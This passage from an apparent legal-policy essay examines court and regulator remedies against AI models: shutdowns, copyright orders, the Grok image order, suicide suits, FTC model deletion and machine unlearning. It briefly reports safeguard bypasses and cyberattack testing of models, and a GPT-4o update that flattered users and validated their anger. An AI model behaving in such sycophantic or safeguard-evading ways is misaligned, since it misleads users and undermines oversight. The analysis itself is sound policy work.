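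Security teams lost access to Mythos 5, the version built for them. A set of US organizations regained access on June 26, after two weeks, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners on June 30. The number of vulnerabilities that went unfound in the meantime is unknown. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, and experts warned Axios that developers might remove abilities defenders rely on in order to avoid similar restrictions. Moussouris predicted that any fix would make the model less useful for defense.

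There are some measurements of what happened to rivals. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, tracked the text that users sent to models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. These are some of the weekly shares:

| Company | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 23–29 | Change over the last two weeks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
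| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Z.ai (China) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |

The article attributes most of Anthropic's loss to Z.ai, which released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16. This is plausible, and Chen and Soni, reporting for a news agency, found experts who said the US restrictions had fueled demand for GLM-5.2. But a strong, cheap new model would have gained users even without the restrictions. The article's daily figures can roughly separate the two causes, and they show no rush to Z.ai before GLM-5.2 appeared. Z.ai's older model handled about 63 billion tokens (small chunks of text) a day before the shutdown, but only 36 to 50 billion a day in the three days between the shutdown and the new model's release. Two of those days were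 a weekend, but Monday's figure was also below the old average.

The zeros in the table also exaggerate the change, since 63 billion tokens a day would have given Z.ai between 1% and 2% of the traffic. Anthropic's later share was only 1.5 percentage points lower than in the week before Fable came out.

OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, and Anthropic also sells directly to many businesses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which uses spending data from a corporate payments company, found that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. This counts businesses that paid any amount, so their use of the models could have fallen even as the percentage rose. Still, these figures show little sign of a lasting loss of customers.

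Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises extended work that had been going on for nearly two years. Anthropic concedes that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so Moussouris's prediction was at least partly right.

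### Copyright orders in Munich and Delhi

Courts have so far made narrower orders about deployed models. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a suit over nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced their lyrics in response to simple prompts. The judges held that the weights of OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, which counted as copying, and that OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, was responsible for the outputs. They ordered OpenAI to stop infringing, refused it a grace period, and found it liable for damages.

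OpenAI can easily comply with the part of this order that covers output. A filter can stop ChatGPT from printing the nine sets of lyrics, and GEMA can check by asking for them. The part that covers storage is harder to comply with, because a filter doesn't change the weights. If storing the lyrics is itself unlawful, OpenAI would have to alter the weights, train a replacement or perhaps keep the models off servers in Germany, since German copyright law covers only acts committed there. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps. It also said the ruling concerned a limited set of lyrics and did not affect its millions of German users, which is probably a fair description of the practical result.

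In India's first major AI copyright case, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI's request to stop OpenAI from using ANI's articles while their lawsuit continued. Justice Amit Bansal issued the ruling on July 24, 2026, after 32 hearings. OpenAI admitted storing ANI's work temporarily during training. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, the judge found that this engaged ANI's exclusive right to reproduce its work, but that an exception for fair dealing protected it.

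ANI also had trouble proving that ChatGPT copied its articles word for word. The articles it submitted came out after OpenAI trained the models, as The Decoder reports, and the judge saw no economic harm because the two companies work in different sectors. OpenAI had already removed ANI's sites from its web crawlers, which made immediate harm harder to show, as the law firm CMS notes in its history of the case. Telangana Today's *ANI vs OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge also thought restricting AI development would hurt innovation and the public interest.

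The Delhi High Court's finding that training ChatGPT on ANI's content was not infringement is provisional. The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Delhi High Court Rules on ANI’s Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the result as a finding of non-infringement, but the suit continues, and the judge recorded that these findings have no bearing on its final outcome.

Neither case did much for safety, because preventing a model from reciting a song doesn't make it less able to help a hacker. But the cases do suggest how judges will treat a request to shut down a popular service. The Munich court confined its order to specific works, and the Delhi court gave weight to the interests of everyone who benefits from the product, much as an American judge would under *Winter*.

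### Sexualized images from Grok

Orders against image generation come closer to stopping a direct harm. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to remove the clothes of real women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and California's attorney general sent xAI a demand to stop. X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Days later, it said it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. When Reuters journalists tested Grok afterwards, it still produced sexualized images for most of their prompts, even when they said the person had not consented.

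In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop making and distributing such images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. The court also barred X from offering Grok while the violation continued. xAI had argued that its new safeguards worked, but Offlimits, the Dutch group that brought the case, had shown shortly before the hearing that Grok could still produce the images.

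This order is well designed in some respects. It forbids a specific result and leaves the method to xAI, whose engineers know the system best. Campaigners can test compliance without seeing the weights or code. The daily penalty makes delay expensive, and the threat of losing Grok on X altogether gives xAI a reason to make the narrow fix work.

It covers only one country and one developer, however. Anyone who wants a fake nude image can still download an open-weight image model and run it at home. That takes more effort than typing a request under someone's photograph, and it doesn't automatically post the result where the victim's friends will see it. The extra effort probably deters many casual abusers, which matters when so much of the harm comes from the number of images. Minnesota's ban on tools that make such images, which changed Grok in that state, also relies on extra effort to deter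 people.

### Changes sought after suicides and violence

The private injury suits against OpenAI mostly seek money, but some also ask judges to redesign ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They asked a California court to make OpenAI:

- verify the age of its users and give parents controls over minors' accounts
- end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm
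- refuse questions about those methods in a way that users cannot get around
- tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts
- warn users about psychological dependence

A month later, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can alert parents if its systems detect signs that a teenager may be in serious danger. It later added a system that estimates whether a user is under 18. The Raines' suit clearly put pressure on OpenAI, but so did an FTC inquiry into chatbots and warnings from state attorneys general, so it is unclear how much of the change the suit caused.

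In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version it replaced. OpenAI wrote and scored the test, which measured the model's answers, not what happened to the people who received them. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people, so even a small change in how the model responds affects many people at risk.

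Some of the requested changes could do harm. A rule that ends every conversation about suicide methods would stop the model from giving instructions, but it would also cut off a frightened person asking for help. An alert to parents could save a child's life, but it could also reveal a child's distress to the parents who are causing it. An order could instead require the model to refuse to give instructions, stay in the conversation and offer a route to a human counselor. Such an order would be harder to draft and test than an automatic cut-off, which makes it less attractive to a judge who has to satisfy Rule 65(d).

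Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, went further than OpenAI. Several families had sued it over harm to teenagers, including Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide. In November 2025 the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms. No court ordered the restriction, so a judge could not punish the company merely for reversing it, unless the settlement terms are part of an enforceable order.

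The eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 want similar changes on a larger scale. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it already has "industry-leading age-specific protections."

Because the states filed separately, one court might require ChatGPT to end a conversation about suicide while another requires it to keep the person talking until help arrives. OpenAI could run different versions in different states, but it would have to test each one. It could instead negotiate a single set of terms with all eight states, which seems more likely to produce a carefully tested model.

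### When switching a model off reduces harm

Whether withdrawing a model makes people safer depends on how much harmful use moves to a substitute and how dangerous that substitute is. If a fraction d of harmful use moves to a substitute that causes r times as much harm for the same amount of use, and the rest stops, total harm becomes d × r times the original. If 40% of harmful use moves to a substitute twice as dangerous, total harm falls by 20%. If the substitute is three times as dangerous, total harm rises by 20%.

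These numbers differ greatly between kinds of user. A teenager who formed an unhealthy attachment to one chatbot may not look for another, so d could be low. A criminal who wants to break into a company will look for another model at once, which makes d close to 1. In that case r matters most, and it depends on the substitute's abilities and safeguards.

British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have had the same help from those models.

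An attacker who had broken through a leading model's safeguards would lose a lot if the model were withdrawn. But if the safeguards were holding, the attacker would lose little, and defenders would lose a useful tool. A judge considering a shutdown over hacking risks should first ask for evidence of whether the safeguards are holding. In the Fable case, the government never published any.

Users may also get around a ban. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet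 restrictions rose. OpenAI restored the service after adding an age check and clearer ways for people to keep their data out of training. The regulator obtained real changes with only a short disruption, but many of the people it meant to protect apparently kept using the unchanged version during the ban.

Any order that changes a model's behavior risks being carried out too hastily. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and found that the model had become so flattering that it validated users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company's standard tests had not caught the problem, and it began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI was under no court deadline for that update, and a developer facing daily fines would have even less time to look for side effects.

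Rasser proposes measures that would ease this pressure by matching the response to the severity of the risk. A narrow way around the safeguards would call for a patch and monitoring. If the model gave wrongdoers moderate help, the response would be restricted access and more detailed logs. Only an acute threat would call for an emergency order. He designed this system for a new federal agency, but a judge could order something similar, such as a filter within days and retraining within months, after agreed tests for new faults. To restrict access by nationality, age or state, the developer would still need a way to identify those users. Without one, even a limited order could shut the model down for everyone, as happened in June.

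## The law of model deletion orders

A model deletion order requires a developer to destroy a model's weights, usually because it trained the model on data it had no right to collect or use. The developer then cannot restart the model, as it could after a shutdown once a court allowed it. The FTC first imposed this remedy in 2019, and *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) counts at least nine later FTC settlements that include it. As of 2025, no defendant had challenged the agency's power to demand deletion.

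### What the FTC ordered

| Company | What the FTC said it did wrong | What it had to delete, besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Told Facebook users that it did not collect identifying information, then harvested it to target advertisements | Any work product from the data, including "algorithms or equations" |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition, and kept photos after users deactivated their accounts | Models and algorithms developed using facial data from the app |
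| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without the parental notice and consent the law requires | Models and algorithms developed using that data |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Used a biased face recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals | Data, models and algorithms derived from customers' photos and videos |

All four orders covered anything that came from the data "in whole or in part," so a company had to delete a model even if only a tiny share of its training data was unlawful.

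Cambridge Analytica, the first target, had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and did not answer the FTC's complaint, so nobody argued about whether the remedy was fair. Everalbum was still in business. It had combined its users' photos with public datasets to build face recognition software for its own app and for business customers. The order required Everalbum to delete photos only of users who had deactivated their accounts, but to delete models built with facial data from any of the app's users. The company had 90 days to delete the models and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, received an order with the same deadline and nearly the same wording.

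The FTC has not applied the remedy consistently. In 2023 it let the camera maker Ring keep models if deleting them was "technically infeasible." The same year, it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's Alexa recordings but let it keep the models already trained on them. Amazon only had to stop training on recordings once they were due to be deleted. Because Amazon did not have to destroy any model, Wilf-Townsend is right to treat the case separately from model deletion, though some commentators count it as such.

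The source of the FTC's power to order model deletion has to be partly inferred. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Rebecca Slaughter, then a commissioner, traced it to the agency's authority to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law." In court, the FTC can ask for a permanent injunction under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. Wilf-Townsend explains that judges then weigh roughly the same factors as under *eBay*, except that the FTC doesn't have to prove irreparable injury. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC cannot use this section to collect money, but he thinks the section still allows model deletion, because deletion involves no payment and only prevents future use.

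If the FTC defends deletion as an injunction against future harm, a judge can ask what harm the model will actually do. The FTC will then find it harder to argue that the company should lose the model simply because it profited from breaking the law.

### The OkCupid photos

In 2014, Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the face recognition company Clarifai, asked the dating service OkCupid for data. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic information. It put no limits on how Clarifai could use the data and did not tell its users, although its privacy policy ruled out this kind of sharing.

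The FTC announced a settlement on March 30, 2026. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which the FTC proposed to a federal court in Texas, would bar OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. The order would last 20 years. It does not require anyone to delete photos or models, and Clarifai is not a defendant.

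PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos. On April 16, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. No court had ordered Clarifai to delete the models, so the deletion was legally voluntary, though the FTC may have pressed for it informally. For the same reason, Clarifai would not be in contempt if its claim about the models turned out to be false.

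A deletion clause in the OkCupid order would probably not have bound Clarifai, because of the same Rule 65(d) limits that apply to other injunctions. The FTC could have sued Clarifai as well. It could also have borrowed a term from the Rite Aid order, which required Rite Aid to ask third parties that had received its customers' images to delete the images and any models derived from them.

On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures." Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the agency may stop requiring them. They note that the FTC did not require deletion in its $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney either. But Meador also said that the agency had not ruled out any remedy and that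 "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem," so the FTC could still order deletion where a model is the problem. Still, a developer that trains on unlawfully collected data has less to fear from the FTC than it did in 2023, and more reason to watch state attorneys general and private plaintiffs.

### Why deletion appeals to enforcers

Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, objected to the agency's 2019 settlement with Google over children's data on YouTube. Google paid a fine but kept the value that the data had added to YouTube's prediction algorithm. When the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete its models, Chopra wrote in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception."

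Slaughter made the same argument in terms of deterrence. She wanted companies considering illegal data collection to conclude that it was "not worth it." Companies usually collect data to build a product. A company that only has to delete the data keeps the product, and it can even use the model to help train the next one. Ordering the model deleted also means the FTC doesn't have to estimate what the data was worth, which is difficult when the profits come from a much larger business.

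Some harm also continues after the original data is gone. Tiffany Li, a law professor whose *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022) was one of the first academic studies of the remedy, says data leaves an "algorithmic shadow" in any model trained on it. In 2023, researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT word for word. A trained model can also harm people whose data the company never had, by guessing their health or sexual orientation. Li proposes giving individuals a legal right to have models deleted, though she concedes this could hurt smaller companies and discourage innovation.

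Hutson and Winters (2022) add in *America's Next "Stop Model!"* that the threat of deletion would make developers keep better records. If a company can lose its main product over one badly sourced dataset, it has a reason to find out where its data came from. They accept that the remedy is blunt and say that its bluntness is how it changes incentives. By their account, a company could contaminate a model merely by failing to update its privacy policy to mention training.

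Better records would help with safety too, since a developer that knows what is in its training data can more easily remove instructions for making weapons. But the threat of deletion could also discourage record-keeping. A plaintiff needs a detailed log of every source to prove that a model contains unlawful data, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to create one. The threat probably improves records only if courts treat missing records as evidence against the developer, or if the law requires developers to keep records.

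### The "no bad bytes" problem

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule and argues that it can be grossly disproportionate. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. By his calculation, the complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that. If OpenAI had unlawfully used those works, or even a single 500-word blog post, the FTC's wording would have required it to destroy GPT-4, including the model's ability to write code and translate Spanish.

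FTC officials often call model deletion "disgorgement," but under the ordinary rules of disgorgement, a wrongdoer gives up only the net profit attributable to the wrong, and the plaintiff must offer at least a reasonable estimate of that profit. These rules don't support deleting a whole model that owes a millionth of its value to illegal data, because most of that value isn't profit from the wrong.

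He doesn't think the FTC's early orders were unfair. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum had specialized models that probably got most of their value from the unlawful data. He is concerned about what happens when private plaintiffs ask for the same wording against a general-purpose model.

His proposed test starts with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If the answer is most of it, deletion is usually appropriate. Otherwise, a court should consider:

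- **Culpability.** Knowing or repeated violations can justify a penalty larger than the gain. A developer that reasonably trusted a data supplier deserves more leniency.
- **Hardship.** The court compares the harm the plaintiff would suffer if the model survived with the harm its destruction would cause the developer. It also considers customers and the wider public.
- **Alternatives.** The court asks whether output filters, further training, unlearning or a license fee would deal with the harm at a lower cost.

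Courts already take a similar approach when a building crosses a property line. They usually let the building stand and make the builder pay if the mistake was honest, the intrusion is small and demolition would be expensive. A builder who knew about the boundary often has to tear the structure down. The comparison works less well for privacy than for financial losses, because payment cannot restore the privacy of someone whose medical history remains available through a chatbot.

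### One dataset in two models

Suppose a company promises the users of its photo app that it will never train AI on their pictures, but then uses nine million of those pictures to train two models. The first recognizes faces and learned from ten million pictures in all. The second is a general-purpose model that learned from 90 billion images and passages of text.

| | Face recognition model | General model |
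|---|---|---|
| Share of training data that is unlawful | 90% | 0.01% |
| Value of the model (assumed) | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Value from the unlawful data, if every item counts equally | $18 million | $1 million |
| Value destroyed for each dollar of unlawful gain | $1.11 | $10,000 |
| Result under the FTC's wording | Delete | Delete |
| Likely result under Wilf-Townsend's test | Delete | Keep, with conditions |

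The FTC's wording treats the two models identically because the company developed both "in part" using the photos. Under Wilf-Townsend's test, the face recognition model fails at the first step because nearly all its value comes from a broken promise, and a judge would hardly need to consider anything else.

If the unlawful data provides a share s of a model's value, deletion destroys 1/s dollars for every dollar of unlawful gain. Even if the general model learned something rare from the photos, and each contributed 100 times as much value as the average item, they would account for only 1% of the model's value, or $100 million. Deletion would still destroy $100 for every dollar gained.

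A large ratio of penalty to gain can be just, because regulators don't catch every violation. If the company had a one in ten chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be about ten times its gain to make breaking the law unprofitable. By that measure, deleting the face recognition model is too light a penalty, and the FTC would need to add a fine if it could. Deleting the general model is about a thousand times too heavy a penalty.

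Culpability counts against both models, because the company broke the same promise each time. If it had also ignored complaints for years, a judge might consider deleting the general model despite the ratio. The decision would then depend on what the model can do with the photos. If a stalker can upload a stranger's picture and get a name, and no filter reliably prevents this, there is a real argument for deletion. If the model refuses such requests nearly every time, a judge would more likely order the company to delete the photos, maintain the filter, test it regularly and compensate the users. That order would let millions of people who had no part in the broken promise keep using the service.

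The percentage of the training data that a set of photos makes up can also be a misleading measure of its effect on a model. Suppose the company first trained the general model lawfully and then fine-tuned a copy of it on the nine million photos to make a face recognition product. The photos would still be only about 0.01% of the copy's training data, but they would provide almost all of its skill at recognizing faces. A court could order the company to delete only the copy.

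The FTC's wording also leaves unclear whether a deletion order covers later models built with the help of the deleted one. Developers often use one model to write or grade training data for the next. Everalbum had to delete models developed "using" its users' data, which might not include a later model that learned only from the first model's output. Cambridge Analytica's order covered anything that "originated" from the data, which arguably would include such a model. On the broader reading, a developer that trained one model on improperly obtained data could have to delete every later model in its family, including those with much better safeguards.

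### Deleting a model because of what it does

Deletion orders have so far been based on how developers obtained their training data. This makes them a poor tool for safety, since a model's danger has little to do with whether its developer had permission to use that data. A harmless model could be subject to deletion because it was trained on a few stolen articles, even as a model that helps criminals attack hospitals stays in use because its training data was lawful.

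Lee therefore treats model deletion as two separate remedies. Data-based deletion responds to a wrong committed in making the model, and it follows the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. Use-based deletion, which resembles a product recall, responds to harm the model causes in use, even if the developer made it lawfully.

Rite Aid's order was a step from the first toward the second. The FTC objected to how the pharmacy chain used face recognition, not only to how it got the images. But the order targeted models derived from the images. Rite Aid had bought its system from another company, so, as Lee points out, the models it had to delete may not have included the one that misidentified people. The vendor could presumably keep selling that model to other shops. The settlement also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, which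 dealt with the harm more directly.

In what Lee calls the algorithmic supply chain, one company collects the data, another trains a model, a third adapts it and a fourth uses it on the public, so deletion can easily punish the wrong company. If a court ordered a general model deleted because one customer had used it to discriminate, every other customer would lose it too, and the customer at fault could buy a replacement. Lee also objects to comparing the world with the model to a world without any model. The developer might have trained a similar model on lawful data, in which case the unlawful data gave it only a small improvement or a few months' head start.

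She proposes a wider range of remedies instead, chosen by whether each one responds to the harm and how it would affect everyone else in the chain. She draws a comparison with car recalls, in which the carmaker normally repairs a fault such as bad brakes and only rarely has to buy back the car and scrap it. The equivalent of a repair for a model would be a patch, a ban on one use, or withdrawal until the developer fixes the fault. Use-based deletion would be reserved for models that no one can fix and that are dangerous even when switched off, for example because someone who stole the weights could do enormous damage.

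No FTC order has addressed a case similar to that one. A judge would need evidence about the model's abilities, the developer's security and the failure of other fixes, and existing law offers little guidance on how to weigh that evidence.

### Destruction under the Copyright Act

Copyright owners have a firmer basis than the FTC for seeking deletion, because the Copyright Act expressly mentions destruction. Under section 503(b), a court that gives final judgment for a copyright owner may order the destruction of infringing copies and of "articles by means of which" they can be reproduced, a phrase that traditionally covered printing plates and molds. Section 503(a) also lets a judge impound such items while the case is pending.

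A plaintiff could argue on two grounds that this section covers a model. The first is that the model is itself a copy, because its weights contain the work. The Munich court that ruled for GEMA accepted this argument about song lyrics, but in November 2025 the High Court in London rejected a similar one in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of Getty's photographs. The second is that the model is like a printing plate, because users can get it to produce copies. This argument is stronger when a model repeats whole articles than when it occasionally reproduces a sentence.

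When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it relied on section 503(b) to request the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporates its articles. By February 2024, four of 16 copyright complaints against generative AI companies had explicitly asked for models to be destroyed, according to a count by the law professor Pamela Samuelson that Wilf-Townsend cites.

As of a 2025 survey, no court had ordered a developer to destroy a generative model. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* required the company to destroy pirated book files but let it keep its models.

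Such an order remains unlikely because section 503(b) permits it but does not require it. Judges apply the same four-part test as in *eBay*, so the Times would have to show that money is not enough and that the order would not harm the public. The first would be hard to show because the Times sells licenses to its articles. OpenAI has also long since replaced the models it offered when the Times sued. An order covering only those models would destroy little of commercial value, and one that included their successors would require proof of how OpenAI trained each one.

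The federal government has given judges another reason for caution. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department told the New York court hearing the publishers' cases that training on their work is fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. The department wrote that rules that hold back American AI companies "threaten national security and give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries" (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). It also argued that licensing costs would leave model training to the few largest technology companies. A spokesperson for the Times replied that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies and that AI companies need to pay fairly.

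The filing is about whether OpenAI broke the law. If training is fair use, the training itself did not infringe, and a court would have little to order destroyed under section 503. But the security argument would be even more useful to OpenAI at the remedy stage. If license fees threaten national security, destroying a leading American model presumably threatens it much more, which would weigh against an injunction.

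The judge need not accept the Justice Department's argument. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court deferred to naval officers' sworn statements about specific exercises, while the department has offered a general legal argument about an industry. The government's position on security has also varied. In June, it forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, treating their availability as the danger.

### Deletion as a bargaining chip

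A plaintiff can benefit from asking for deletion without getting it. Suppose an author has an even chance of winning $1 million in damages. Ignoring legal costs, the developer should be willing to settle for up to $500,000. Now suppose the author also asks the court to destroy a model worth $10 billion, and the developer's lawyers put the chance of that at one in a thousand. This adds $10 million to the developer's expected loss, so the developer might settle for up to $10.5 million, 21 times as much.

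The developer could respond to a deletion order by retraining the model without the author's book, so its loss might be much smaller. If retraining and lost sales cost $1 billion, the threat adds $1 million, which is still twice the value of the original claim. The developer may also face many such claims. If 100 unrelated plaintiffs each have a one in a thousand chance of winning a deletion order, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%.

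The threat of deletion gives plaintiffs leverage only because the lack of rulings leaves people unsure whether a judge would order it. A lawyer can tell a client that deletion is very unlikely, but cannot point to an appeals court that has said so. Investors, lenders and large customers may also worry about a lawsuit that puts the main product at risk, and the developer may pay to reassure them.

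It is rarely clear how much the threat of model deletion affects the size of a settlement. Texas asked for model deletion in a lawsuit over Meta's use of face recognition, and Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. But the Texas law also allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and Meta had millions of users in the state, so the penalties alone could explain the amount.

Even a plaintiff who wins a deletion order may not want to enforce it. Wilf-Townsend expects the two sides to bargain, with the developer paying the plaintiff to give up the right to have the model destroyed. He considers this reasonable when most of the model's value comes from the plaintiff's data, but otherwise compares it to extortion. In either case the model stays in use, so a private deletion suit does little to address concerns about what the model can do.

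A public enforcer, such as the FTC or a state attorney general, can't easily justify taking money to let a company keep an unlawful model, but it can withdraw a demand for deletion in exchange for independent testing or stronger security. Those terms could make the model safer, but a company that fears an unlikely deletion order might also agree to terms that no judge would have ordered.

A judge could limit the pressure by deciding early whether deletion is a realistic possibility. The first step of Wilf-Townsend's test suits an early ruling because a rough estimate is often enough. A judge can see without a full trial that one novel contributed very little to a model trained on trillions of words. If the judge ruled out deletion, the author and the developer would bargain over the $1 million.

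## What a deletion order removes in practice

If the two sides don't settle and a court enforces an order to delete a model, the developer usually has many files derived from the unlawful data by then, and other companies may hold more.

### Following one order through a model's family

Suppose a developer trained a general-purpose model partly on patient records it had no right to use. During training, it saved checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) so it could recover from a crash. It fine-tuned the finished base model into a chatbot and a coding tool, and gave copies to two cloud companies that resell them. It also distilled the chatbot into a smaller, cheaper model. A year later, it used some of the chatbot's answers to train its next flagship model, and a rival secretly trained its own model on the chatbot's answers too.

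The FTC's "in whole or in part" wording would apply to this family roughly as follows:

| Item | Does the wording cover it? | Could an auditor find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Yes, under a separate clause on data | Mostly, by searching the developer's storage |
| Base model | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoints and backups | Yes | Only with full access to storage and logs |
| Chatbot and coding tool | Yes | Usually, because training logs name the starting model |
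| Copies at cloud companies | Yes, if the developer can have them deleted | Yes, from contracts and the cloud companies' records |
| Developer's distilled model | Unclear | Yes, if the logs are complete |
| Next flagship model | Unclear | Only if the logs give the source of all its training data |
| Rival's model | No, because the order doesn't bind the rival | Rarely |
| Stolen or downloaded copies | Not in practice | No |

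Checkpoints are easy to overlook, and one saved late in training works nearly as well as the finished model. An auditor can search for exact copies of a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. But converting the weights to a more compact format changes the hash, so a developer could easily evade the search. Training logs and storage bills are better leads for finding remaining copies.

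It is unclear whether a deletion order covers models that learned only from the chatbot's answers. A small difference in wording can decide this, as the Everalbum and Cambridge Analytica orders show. Another term, used in WW's settlement, might also cover such models. According to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, it barred the company from "disclosing, using or benefitting from" the children's data. A flagship model that learned from the chatbot arguably benefits from the patient records, though a court might find that link too remote.

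Perhaps no one independently checks whether a company has carried out a deletion order. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, told the FTC in January 2022 that it had deleted its models, and the evidence Mintz cites for the deletion is the company's own compliance report.

### What it means to remove data from a model

A court might prefer to keep the useful parts of the family and remove only the influence of the patient records. It would then need a definition of success. Let D be all the training data, F the part to remove and A the training procedure. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. A(D) is therefore a range of possible models, some more probable than others. An unlearning procedure U alters the finished model, and its goal is

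U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D without F).

In words, the altered model should be statistically indistinguishable from a model trained without the data. The approximate version of this goal requires that, for every set S of possible models,

P[U(A(D), F) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D without F) is in S] + δ,

and that the same holds with the two sides swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the closer the match.

*AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023) explains what a bound of this kind means for someone examining the model. Suppose an examiner's test wrongly flags 5% of clean models as contaminated. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the test can catch a contaminated model at most 5.5% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. If ε is 1, the limit rises to 13.6%. If ε is 3, the limit is above 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. A judge told that a model has "provably" unlearned some data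 should therefore ask for the value of ε.

For large language models, there is usually no such value. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nearly all the methods that come with proofs were developed for simpler models, such as image classifiers, and that the proofs don't carry over to large language models. A July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, still describes true forgetting in these models as an open challenge.

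### From full retraining to output filters

Full retraining meets the definition exactly. The developer removes the records from its dataset, discards the old model and trains a new one from random weights. It then has to repeat the fine-tuning and safety training. The hard part is finding every copy of the records, including quotations and summaries of them in other documents.

Even removing all the targeted data doesn't control what the new model produces. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator trained without any unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw him because its training data included personal photographs that showed him and that people had licensed for reuse. A model could likewise guess a patient's illness without having been trained on the patient's file.

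Training in separable parts reduces the computation needed for retraining. In the best-known method, SISA, the developer splits the data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, one slice at a time, saving a checkpoint after every slice. The system combines the models' answers into a single answer. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last checkpoint before that record.

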